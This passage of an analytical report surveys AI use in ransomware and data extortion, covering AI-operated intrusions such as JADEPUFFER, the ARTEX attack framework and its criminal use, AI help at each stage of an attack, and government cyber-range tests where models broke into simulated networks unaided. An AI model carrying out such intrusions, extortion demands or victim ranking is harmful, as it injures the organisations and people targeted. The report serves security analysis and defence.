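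Press coverage made slightly stronger claims than the research. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, wrote that the attackers had relied heavily on AI and quoted Bitdefender as calling the attack the "first case of this kind". Baciu's full sentence claims only that it is the first such case the company has investigated.

### From AI-generated to AI-operated attacks

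Baciu sorts attacks that involve AI into three broad categories. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, AI conducts the intrusion itself, choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting. We can read these as a rough scale of how far AI has moved from building tools to carrying out the attack, but an attack can fit more than one category. A model might write the ransomware and a person deploy it, or the reverse.

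The British ransomware seller whom Anthropic reported in 2025 belongs at the AI-generated end, if Anthropic was right that the seller could not program without Claude. Ransomware 3.0 was both AI-generated and AI-operated. It is the only case here in which it is certain that no person took part during the attack, because the researchers set it up that way in an experiment on their own machines. The software samples that ESET called PromptLock also fit both descriptions, but there was no attack to classify.

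The 3AM case lies between AI-assisted and AI-operated. Parts of the intrusion were AI-operated if a program passed the model's commands directly to the schools' computers, but it was closer to AI-assisted if the attacker copied and pasted them. GTG-2002 was AI-operated for long stretches, though a person directed it.

JADEPUFFER comes closest to a fully AI-operated attack on a real victim. The speed and precision of the corrections make it likely that an agent ran the June intrusion from break-in to ransom note without anyone approving each step. The evidence comes only from Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks and has not named the victim, but Clark published much of the code and the exact times, so other specialists can at least examine his reasoning.

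An agent has therefore probably carried out the technical part of a ransomware attack on its own at least once. No published case shows an agent committing the whole crime, from choosing a victim to collecting the money. In JADEPUFFER, a person chose the victim, and there is no sign that anyone paid the ransom.

Clark nevertheless told CyberScoop that the skill needed to run a full ransomware operation had dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent". The administrator's password is a reason to doubt this. Choosing a victim and renting a server take little skill, but getting full control of a company's databases can take considerable skill or money, and nobody has explained how this operator did it.

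## What changed when AI attack tools became free to download?

The person behind JADEPUFFER had to set up an agent before using it to attack a company. In July 2026, a few weeks after that attack, a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, an attack framework with most of that setup already done. Anyone could download it for free, and by autumn both criminals and state-backed spies were using it.

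### What a framework adds to a model

A chatbot that doesn't refuse can explain a step of an intrusion, but the user has to know what to ask next. An agent does more of the work, though the GTG-2002 operator still gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods and priorities. An attack framework's developer has already decided how to divide an intrusion into tasks and connected the model to the tools, so the user mainly has to supply a target.

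*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by security researchers at Cisco Talos, explains the design. A planner agent takes a target and an objective from the user and breaks the objective into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools, and the framework keeps a shared record of their findings and progress. Once a task has begun, the user has relatively little to do.

Agents in a framework share a record, so whatever one finds is available to the rest. This helps beginners because an intrusion produces far more text than anyone could sensibly paste into a chat. Most of it is useless, and a beginner can't tell which line will matter an hour later. The agents also change tactics when an attempt fails, as Sabin (2026) reports in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, so they can keep working around the clock without constant supervision.

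In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the body, frame and wheels. Few people who can drive a car could build one around an engine. Anthropic has likewise argued that an attacker's harness will become a better sign of how dangerous they are than the number of techniques they use. The Chinese espionage group it reported in November 2025 used about as many techniques as attackers it rated a medium risk, but had an agent link those techniques together. Anthropic was referring to harnesses that attackers build themselves, whereas attackers could use ARTEX without building one.

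Meyers told ABC News that would-be hackers "now only need the intent", and Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, said that even his grandmother could use ARTEX. Meyers added that the grandmother would need to read Chinese, the language of the original version. Both were exaggerating, because the user still needs access to a model and somewhere to run the framework, and an extortionist also needs a way to turn stolen data into money.

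The Netherlands' national cyber security centre tested ARTEX on an outdated laboratory server running GitLab, which companies use to store and manage program code. The framework took control of the server in 35 minutes at a cost of €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Criminals used to pay brokers hundreds or thousands of dollars for access to a company's network. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the test compromised one neglected server rather than a company's network, but at €2 each an attacker could afford to try a great many servers.

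### From security test to FBI notice

ARTEX's developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, released it for authorised security testing as open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) notes that the project's page told users not to try it on real online systems. Criminals ignored the warning almost at once, and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates malicious use from August at the latest.

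The case that made ARTEX famous began in late September, when somebody started breaking into South Korean financial firms and copying their customers' data. CrowdStrike traced the activity to a server running ARTEX (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The attacker had left folders open to the internet, including records of AI coding sessions, so investigators could read some of what the attacker had typed. Investigators of JADEPUFFER and the 3AM attack had to infer the use of AI from commands that reached the victim.

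*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services, including a loan enquiry service for brokers and a system that let bank employees work from their phones. Security teams tend to give less attention to such systems than to a bank's main website or app, and the FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding them.

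The attacker took personal information on about 67,000 people, by the FBI's count. Yegaram Savings Bank and Shinhan Bank account for nearly all of them, having reported about 40,000 and 25,000 respectively. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). At least nine banks had disclosed attacks or appeared in local reports as targets, so most of the attempts seem to have yielded little or nothing. It is uncertain whether one person was behind them all, and in early October the police were still considering both an individual and an organised group (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

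Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes Autumn-27 as saying that the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent". Autumn-27 denied any connection with the attacks and promised to stop updating the tool and to keep its code private from then on.

In its notice of 13 November, the FBI warned that a variety of attackers were using ARTEX against organisations around the world, including banks, hospitals, governments and energy companies. It reported that in some intrusions, attackers had gone from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. Gaining such access and spreading through a network used to take days or weeks.

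The FBI gives the three-hour figure without saying how many intrusions were that fast or how many attempts failed. It cites the same publication for this figure as for an attack on ConnectWise, an American supplier of IT management software. Microsoft attributes that attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, so professionals may have carried out the fastest intrusions. The figure also covers only the time taken to gain privileged access. Cox writes that, according to the FBI, ARTEX can finish an entire hack within a few hours, which is more than the notice claims.

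The FBI also states that the framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The design makes this plausible, but the best-documented users are poor examples of such people. The South Korean attacker had written instructions telling the model how to conduct a security test, and asked it to draft a security researcher's résumé that CrowdStrike thinks contained the attacker's own details. This suggests that the attacker had at least some familiarity with the field.

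There are signs that free tools attracted less careful users. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, report in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026) that many operators never secured the web page from which they controlled ARTEX. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of these control pages open to the internet. Authorised testers may run some of them, and experienced attackers can be careless too, so the figure is not a count of unskilled criminals. The FBI thinks the total number of installations is much higher, because many will be on private networks.

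On 5 December the FBI published a second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI. The warning describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks and adds law enforcement to the list of targets.

### Theft, espionage and ransom demands

Most of the known attacks with ARTEX were theft or espionage. No ransom demand is known in the South Korean bank case, and the attacker's files suggest a plan to sell the data instead. In one session, the attacker asked where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data and wanted help finding groups that trade in it.

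CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It cited a Chinese tool and instructions written in Chinese, which support only the claim about language, but the questions about selling data support the financial motive. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) relays a report by BleepingComputer that the attacker had no specific plan for making money. Both accounts may be right, since the attacker seems to have broken into several financial firms before working out what to do with the data. That is understandable if ARTEX made the break-ins easy but gave no help with making money from them.

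Press reports say the attacker put these questions to Claude. The attacker certainly used Claude Code, but Bot Mutiny points out that some sessions ran on other companies' models, so Claude may not have answered the questions.

ARTEX was free, but its users still had to pay for an AI model. Amazon found other criminals who avoided this cost by using ARTEX to steal the keys businesses use for paid access to AI models. They then used the stolen access to search for more keys, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Amazon also found a campaign that used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, though this was fraud rather than extortion.

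*ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes similar thefts that Check Point had investigated. Signing certificates show that a program comes from its stated maker, so a thief can use them to pass off malware as legitimate software. McCarthy and Ramati followed one operator whose activity they linked, with varying confidence, to more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried many ways into each organisation and, at one of them, obtained private program code and the passwords stored with it, but their account doesn't cover what happened after the theft.

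State-backed groups have used ARTEX on a larger scale. According to the FBI, the ConnectWise attack opened a way into the systems of more than 2,250 customers. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another group's campaign as espionage, and Sabin reports that the campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Much of ARTEX's best-known use therefore had nothing to do with ransoms.

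In other cases the attackers' purpose is unclear. The software platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack both reported attacks involving ARTEX in November. Sabin also reports that Chinese-speaking hackers used Cairn, a similar framework, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found attackers using CyberStrikeAI, another free framework, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers gained control of whole networks, which would be enough to deploy ransomware, but it is not known whether they meant to.

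South Korean police say they have found one group that combined AI tools with extortion. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), they accuse seven people of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal information and internal records from more than 90 hospitals, private academies and businesses. The suspects allegedly used AI tools to hack 60 of their targets and demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 victims. The demands averaged about 9.5 million won per victim, or several thousand dollars, far below those in the GTG-2002 case.

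This ring has no known link to ARTEX, and its thefts began in September 2025, ten months before ARTEX was released. The alleged ringleader was also not a novice, since police say he learned to hack while carrying out practice attacks for a security company. The case shows that criminals with AI tools do demand ransoms, but it provides little evidence of what changed when a framework became free.

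Cisco Talos considers it highly likely that frameworks will one day steal data and then launch ransomware without human help. This forecast is consistent with Bob McArdle's view that ransomware groups had changed their process little by late 2026. The FBI's summary describes ARTEX as automating intrusions only up to data theft.

Even so, someone who already has a hospital's records only has to send the hospital a demand to attempt extortion, although getting paid is harder. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks are noisy, which should help defenders notice them, but that a criminal after money may only need to take something valuable before anyone responds. That would favor data theft over encryption, which takes more work.

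Some of the thefts may have led to extortion that nobody has disclosed. No ransom demands are known, but ARTEX is less than six months old, and companies that receive a demand often keep it quiet.

### The dispute over open release

Security companies and their customers use tools like ARTEX to look for weaknesses before an attacker does, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). South Korea's banks turned to AI tools to test their own systems after the October breaches, according to Park's *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI now recommends automated testing, on the grounds that occasional tests by people measure only how well an organisation withstands attackers working at human speed.

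Defenders of open release can also point out that the tools rely on old weaknesses. Meyers told ABC News that AI had produced no new classes of attack and that "we know how to defend against this stuff". In *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, written for the digital rights group SMEX, Ghandour (2026) agrees that ARTEX exploits familiar mistakes such as forgotten passwords. But Ghandour argues that attackers can now find and use these mistakes in an afternoon, whereas organisations used to get away with them for months.

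Ghandour's point seems stronger. A known fix doesn't help organizations that haven't applied it, and the tools make some minor weaknesses more dangerous. Italy's cybersecurity agency observed agents combining several low-impact flaws into a serious attack, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Security teams with limited time usually fix the most severe flaws first, so minor ones can remain exploitable for years.

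Withdrawing a tool after criminals have adopted it has not worked well. The FBI found that modified versions, archived copies and a paid edition of ARTEX remained available after October, and Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing it. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and discontinued it two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then other developers had made more than 1,300 copies, and some are still accessible. Both tools had carried a notice telling users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test.

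The copies can also endanger the people who use them. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that at least one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for someone else. ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of any surviving version of CyberStrikeAI. An experienced attacker might inspect the code first, but a novice probably could not. The risk may discourage a few beginners, though criminals have long sold one another booby-trapped software without much effect on demand.

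Withdrawing the tool may still help, because the original author stops improving it. But others can improve the copies, and several similar frameworks exist. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of one, PentAGI, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

The failure of withdrawal does not show that developers should release such tools freely. A company can test its own network with a framework obtained under its own name from a supplier that checks its customers. Free and anonymous downloads mainly help testers who cannot afford this or do not want to wait, including small firms and independent researchers, who would be worse off without them.

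Such controls would hinder skilled attackers less. McCarthy and Ramati have already seen some using their own harnesses, and a state can pay people to build one. Beginners most need a ready-made framework because they can't build their own, so restricting future frameworks like ARTEX before release would hinder them most. It would not affect the copies of ARTEX that people already have.

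## Which steps of an attack can be automated, and which still need people?

ARTEX can break into a company and copy its data, but an extortionist must then make a demand, deal with the victim and collect the money. Published cases show criminals using AI in seven of the eight stages of an attack, all except collecting the money. The evidence is much stronger for some stages than for others, and every stage still needs some human work.

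### What criminals ask Claude to do

The most detailed public count comes from Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, who summarised the activity of each of 832 banned accounts and matched the techniques in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK. This public catalogue groups attack techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in or avoiding detection. The matching produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques between March 2025 and March 2026.

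Most users wanted help preparing an attack. About 69% developed tools, mainly malware, and 65% disguised files or code. About 56% sought help collecting data from computers, and 55% wanted to disable defences. Far fewer used Claude for the later work inside a victim's network. Moving between machines made up 0.7% of the observations and gaining higher privileges 2.4%. Copying data out and damaging or locking systems ("impact" in the catalogue) made up 2.8% each.

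In the second half of the year, searches for user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

These figures count types of request, not hours of work or successful attacks. The sample covers all kinds of malicious hacking, not just extortion. It includes only people whom Anthropic caught using Claude, so it would miss a gang running an open-weight model on its own computers. It also ends four months before ARTEX was released. The low figure for moving between machines is therefore a poor guide to what criminals were doing by late 2026. Guru and colleagues give no separate figures for negotiating ransoms or laundering money.

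Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* used an earlier version of the data, covering 793 attackers over 11 months. The typical attacker had sought AI help with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or more. TechTarget's statement that attackers used AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques" could be misread as the total for all attackers. The number of techniques is also a weak sign of danger. In the full sample, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 between an account's range of techniques and the risk score they gave it.

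### Choosing targets

Choosing targets mostly means sorting possible victims. Claude did some of this sorting for the GTG-2002 operator, though by country and technology rather than by wealth.

Newer malware ranks victims by value. A criminal who uses an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other valuable data from infected computers, can soon have more victims than anyone could examine. *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* (2026), a notice from UT Austin RSOC, a university security centre, describes piles of tens of thousands of stolen records. Nobody ever read most of them, which made ordinary victims safer.

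An infostealer called Dolphin X removes some of that protection. Its "AI Profiler" scores each infected machine by its installed software and its owner's browsing, then sends the criminal a daily ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Dolphin X Stealer Employs AI Profiling to Prioritize Targets*. The security company Varonis obtained the criminals' control panel and studied it in a laboratory.

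*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, describes VOLTA, malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and then sends a commercial AI model facts about the victim, including their employer and home address. The model writes a report on each victim that ranks their assets by how much money a criminal could make from them and assesses their security habits. Fetterman considers this new because the model does an intelligence analyst's job and adds nothing to the malware's ability to steal. The notes to *The VOLTA infostealer*, an episode of the company's podcast Talos Takes, say that this analysis had been the bottleneck, since stealing data in bulk was already easy.

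VOLTA is only indirectly relevant to extortion because it estimates the value of what an individual owns, including gaming accounts, whereas an extortionist wants to know what an organisation can pay. But an employee's password can give an attacker access to a company, and a report that names the employer makes a valuable password easier to spot. *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions* (Dutta, 2026) reports that Talos did not track whether anyone had used VOLTA on real victims. Criminals can get software that ranks victims with AI, but nobody has shown that it led to a particular extortion attack.

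A model can rank hospitals by revenue, but a person still makes the final choice of target, as in JADEPUFFER, because that person could go to prison for the attack.

### Getting in

AI has now found weaknesses and used them to break in in many real attacks, including those on South Korean banks with ARTEX. Cisco Talos found another case in records that AI coding tools had left on criminals' computers. An apparently French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a system that searched the internet for vulnerable servers and took passwords and program code from them. One folder alone held 3,048 source files. Talos judged this person to be better at running intrusions than at programming, so AI seems to have supplied much of the programming skill the operator lacked.

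Criminals with AI still buy access from other criminals. GLOBAL GROUP, a ransomware service that appeared in June 2025 and advertised AI negotiation, relied heavily on initial access brokers, according to a report for the security company EclecticIQ (Büyükkaya, 2025, *GLOBAL GROUP*). Earlier that year, when a broker was asking $1,000 for access to an American law firm, the group's manager offered either to buy the access or to share the proceeds.

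Coker reports that Bob McArdle of TrendAI expects frameworks like ARTEX to make simple access less valuable, and that he thinks access brokers will sell higher privileges inside a network instead. People still have to provide the tools, the servers, and either an account with an AI company or a computer that can run a model, whether they buy access or let an agent find it.

### Spreading through the network

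AI has helped real attackers with this stage too. The GTG-2002 operator used Claude for advice on moving between machines, the JADEPUFFER agent explored its victim's network, and a model probably wrote the corrections when the 3AM attacker was linking the schools' user accounts.

While investigating a ransomware attack, IBM found a script the attacker had installed to control an infected server. IBM thinks a language model probably wrote it. IBM could not identify the model, but the script's quality suggested a fairly weak one. The script appeared late in the attack, so the attacker may have been testing it on a live victim.

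This use of AI was still uncommon in Anthropic's sample, but Guru and colleagues gave the accounts involved an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. They found no other technique that was as strong a sign of a dangerous user.

People still seem to provide the starting point, such as the administrator's password in JADEPUFFER, and to choose the tasks, as Baciu concluded about the schools attack.

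### Taking data

Reading the stolen files is the slow part of this stage, and AI has probably changed it more than any other part of the commercial work. Arran Roberts, a partner at the law firm Kennedys, said in Insurance Business' *Ransomware gangs are using AI to fake your clients' legal exposure* that attackers had never before solved the problem of understanding the data they stole.

FulcrumSec, a data-theft extortion group that began operating around September 2025, appears to have used ChatGPT to analyze the data it stole. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) treats the group as a leading example of criminals using AI to gain leverage over victims. FulcrumSec gave vx-underground, an online archive of malware research, an illustrated account of what one victim's files contained. vx-underground commented that the group had done "every bit of research and write up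 for me", according to Uren's newsletter, Risky Business. FulcrumSec also claimed to have paid for ChatGPT with a key stolen from the same victim, which would mean that the victim paid for the analysis of its own data, but only the group's word supports this.

The prices of another ransomware service, Anubis, give a rough idea of what this reading is worth. Sophos reports that in early 2025 Anubis offered affiliates 80% of the ransom for an ordinary attack with encryption, but only 60% for data theft alone, in which the victim was shown an "investigative article" analysing its sensitive files. If the difference mainly paid for the article, the reading and writing cost an affiliate a fifth of the ransom. An affiliate could keep that share by doing the work with a good language model.

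The sorting can be incomplete because an extortionist needs only enough damaging files to frighten the victim. In the Ransomware 3.0 experiment, the better model missed almost a third of the sensitive files, and newer models would probably find more. A person still has to decide which files to use and should check that they contain what the model reported.

### Locking systems

Most of the evidence here comes from the laboratory and a few real cases. In the Ransomware 3.0 experiment, models encrypted files. In the real cases, the British seller apparently relied on Claude to write ransomware, and the JADEPUFFER agent encrypted a company's records but lost the key.

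Criminals had automated much of this stage without AI. GLOBAL GROUP's affiliates could build a version of its ransomware for each victim from a control panel, choosing how much of each file to encrypt and what to name the encrypted files. The ransomware was adapted from an older program called Mamona. A criminal who can lease tested software has little reason to trust an agent to write new ransomware during an attack, though someone hoping to avoid sharing the ransom might take the risk. Either way, somebody has to make sure the decryption key works and is kept safe.

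### Setting the demand

Claude used stolen financial records to work out ransom amounts for the GTG-2002 operator and wrote a separate note for each victim. Some gangs also back their demands with legal arguments, which they were apparently using AI to write by mid-2026.

In *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026), lawyers at Kennedys, which advises organisations after attacks, said that established gangs send victims an AI-generated report that supposedly identifies the stolen data and the resulting legal liabilities. One of the lawyers, Roberts, said his team saw several examples in one week, although his colleague Alexandra O'Hare said the tactic was not yet widespread.

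One of these reports listed the highest penalties that regulators could in theory impose. It left out the type of data involved and the circumstances that would normally reduce a fine. A frightened executive might then think a large ransom was cheap by comparison.

A report of this kind may be based on assumptions about what such a company normally holds rather than on the stolen files. Roberts said the lawyers did not know whether the criminals really had the documents or how they had produced the reports. Presumably the lawyers also don't know how much of the writing AI did. The reports can also help victims. O'Hare pointed out that when one mentions a particular folder, investigators know where to look.

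A person normally still sets or approves the ransom amount. There is good evidence that AI can produce a detailed and alarming demand, but nobody has published evidence that victims pay more because of it.

### Negotiating

The best-documented negotiating chatbot belonged to GLOBAL GROUP. According to IT Brew (2025), victims reached it through the group's negotiation page, which showed a countdown timer and let them upload an encrypted file to test the decryption. Büyükkaya says the system let affiliates who didn't speak English deal with victims more effectively.

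It is less clear whether the chatbot did any bargaining. Researchers at Picus Security reviewed transcripts in which chatbots demanded more than $1 million, according to Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025). Büyükkaya shows a demand for $1 million within 48 hours but attributes it to an affiliate. Affiliates could watch the conversations, set the deadlines and talk to victims themselves, so the chatbot may only have passed on a price that a person had chosen.

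A chatbot can handle the start of a negotiation because most start in much the same way. SC Media reports that before GLOBAL GROUP, gangs such as Black Basta and Hive used automated replies and scripted threats. A language model can also answer unexpected questions and write in the victim's language.

ISACA, an association for IT professionals, describes GLOBAL GROUP as "now defunct". But McArdle said in November 2026 that some other groups were using chatbots for the first stages of negotiation.

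DragonForce, a larger ransomware group, helps its human negotiators prepare. In August 2025 it introduced a "data analysis service" that gives affiliates telephone scripts, draft letters to the victim's managers and legal-sounding advice, according to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight*. The group has also told victims that it employs lawyers. Risky Business reports that the security company GuidePoint believes DragonForce uses language models to invent plausible pressure of this kind, though GuidePoint has not observed it doing so.

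No published case appears to show a chatbot negotiating a discount with a victim and securing the payment. The criminal still has to decide how far to lower the price, whether to believe a victim who claims to have no money, and whether to carry out a threat. A bad decision can cost the criminal the whole ransom, which is a good reason to keep a person in charge even if a model could write every message.

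### Collecting the money

There is no published case of AI collecting or laundering a ransom. The Bitcoin address in JADEPUFFER's ransom note may not have belonged to the attacker.

Sending cryptocurrency from one address to another takes only ordinary software. Spending it is harder because exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually check their customers' identity. The criminal therefore needs a false identity, an exchange that skips these checks, or a partner who will take the coins and hand over cash. The last two depend on other people being willing to break the law.

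AI might make a false identity easier to use, since fraudsters have already used live deepfakes to pass the exchanges' identity checks. An agent could also plan a series of transfers, but it could not stop a stranger who collects the cash from keeping it.

### Servers and trust

A person still has to obtain the servers used throughout the attack, which run the agent, store the stolen data and publish it if the victim refuses to pay. AI can set up and maintain these servers. In one case that Cisco Talos studied, a bulk-email operator often gave the AI only a goal and left it to configure the system and repair faults. But the criminal must still rent and pay for the servers, and avoid being traced through them. GLOBAL GROUP tried to hide its leak site, but a configuration mistake exposed the address of the server in Russia.

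Criminals also have to trust one another. Büyükkaya thinks GLOBAL GROUP was probably a new name for BlackLock, a ransomware service that had lost standing after researchers broke into its leak site and other criminals posted details of its weaknesses. GLOBAL GROUP's operator promised affiliates 85% of each ransom and advertised AI negotiation. A model could have written the whole sales pitch, but affiliates still had to believe that he would pay them.

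A criminal who can do more with agents needs fewer partners, so trust between criminals may become less important in the first five stages. The victim's trust will still matter, because people pay a ransom expecting a working key or hoping that the thief will keep quiet, and an unknown criminal with an agent has no record of doing either.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

Agents invent details and lose data, but they correct these mistakes far more easily when the mistakes cause an error. The JADEPUFFER agent fixed the cause of a failed login within seconds, but when it threw away the encryption key, no error occurred to prompt a correction. The model in the schools attack wrote commands that did not match the backup software's documentation, a mistake the software could reveal by rejecting the request. A wrong payment address is worse because the criminal may discover it only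 after the victim has paid.

The cases from Cisco Talos show the same weakness over longer periods. The bulk-email operator's system failed Google's sender-identity checks day after day and reported impossible figures. The operator often noticed and told the AI to investigate. In much of the recorded work, the AI was fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. The French-speaking operator's software mislabelled security flaws and had features that did not work as described.

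Technical stages are easier to automate than they look, partly because a command usually works or fails immediately and the agent can try again. But a badly judged ransom demand may get no reply, which could mean that the victim is angry, insured, bankrupt or talking to the police.

Errors matter less when the aim is to frighten people. An exaggerated legal report can work if the victim acts before checking it. But a gang that claims to hold files it never took may lose the negotiation when the victim asks for proof.

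### The eight stages compared

| Stage | What criminals have used AI to do | Strength of the evidence | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Search for exposed systems; rank infected machines by value | Several real cases of searching; two malware products that rank victims, with no confirmed link to extortion | Choose the crime and the victim, and accept the legal risk |
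| 2. Getting in | Find and use weaknesses; collect passwords | Many real cases | Provide tools, servers and access to a model; sometimes buy the way in |
| 3. Spreading | Explore networks; move between machines; correct failed attempts | Several real cases; 54 of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's sample | Set priorities and choose tasks; sometimes supply a powerful password |
| 4. Taking data | Copy, sort and summarise files | Several real cases, some known mainly from the criminals' own claims | Decide which files to use and check them |
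| 5. Locking systems | Write ransomware; encrypt files | Laboratory tests and a few real cases, including one in which the agent lost the key | Obtain reliable software and keep the key safe |
| 6. Setting the demand | Estimate a ransom; write notes and legal threats | Several real cases; no evidence that victims pay more | Set or approve the price and the deadline |
| 7. Negotiating | Open conversations; write in the victim's language; draft threats | One well-documented service and brief reports of others | Bargain, and decide whether to carry out threats |
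| 8. Collecting the money | Nothing in published cases | None | Launder the cryptocurrency and find partners who will exchange it for cash |

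## How much skill does an attacker still need?

AI can now do much of the technical work in an extortion attack, but experts disagree about how far this opens the crime to untrained people. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that intent is now enough, because tools such as ARTEX have "outsourced" the skills. Researchers at Cisco Talos studied the records that AI coding tools had left on the computers of criminals and other users, and found that what people achieve with AI depends largely on the skills they already had.

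Meyers' best support comes from tests in which a model works almost alone. Talos' view draws its support from watching people.

### Models working alone

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

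The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it contained no weak route left by its designers for models to find. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

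Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours given in the title and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. A criminal group would once have needed an expert for this kind of work.

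The test conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the test cannot show whether defenders would have caught the intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models can spread through a network than of how well they can get into one.

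The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to explore but also fewer ways in. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair as a description of the models' abilities, but a criminal cannot count on matching those results, because the public version has safeguards and a real company may have somebody watching for attacks.

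The same models still fail at some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated "Elite".

In 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading ones by six to ten months in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The institute has since found a narrower gap, but it warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability. If they do, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra within about a year.

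### Why a solo score does not measure uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human performance that results from access to AI. Measuring it requires comparing how people perform with and without the AI. In the attack on Zero Energy, specialists set up the models, which then carried out the attack alone. A perfect score there shows what the models can do, but not how much they would help a particular criminal.

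The uplift may be smaller than the model's solo score suggests. An expert who could have broken in anyway saves time but gains no new ability. A novice may set the model up badly, get only refusals, or fail to notice that it is making no progress. Uplift also includes only what AI adds to the help people already have, such as search engines, ready-made scripts and rented ransomware. But the solo score could instead understate the danger, because a model that fails alone at one obstacle might succeed with a hint from a person.

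Language models may score well on tests without giving novices much practical help. They do well on biology tests, but in a randomised trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025, only 5.2% of those with a language model completed a set of practical laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with just the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The comparison with hacking is imperfect, because an agent can carry out steps of an attack itself, while a chatbot cannot do laboratory work. The more of an attack an agent can finish alone, the less its user's skill matters, and the better its score when working alone predicts what a novice could do with it.

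### A trial with 157 people

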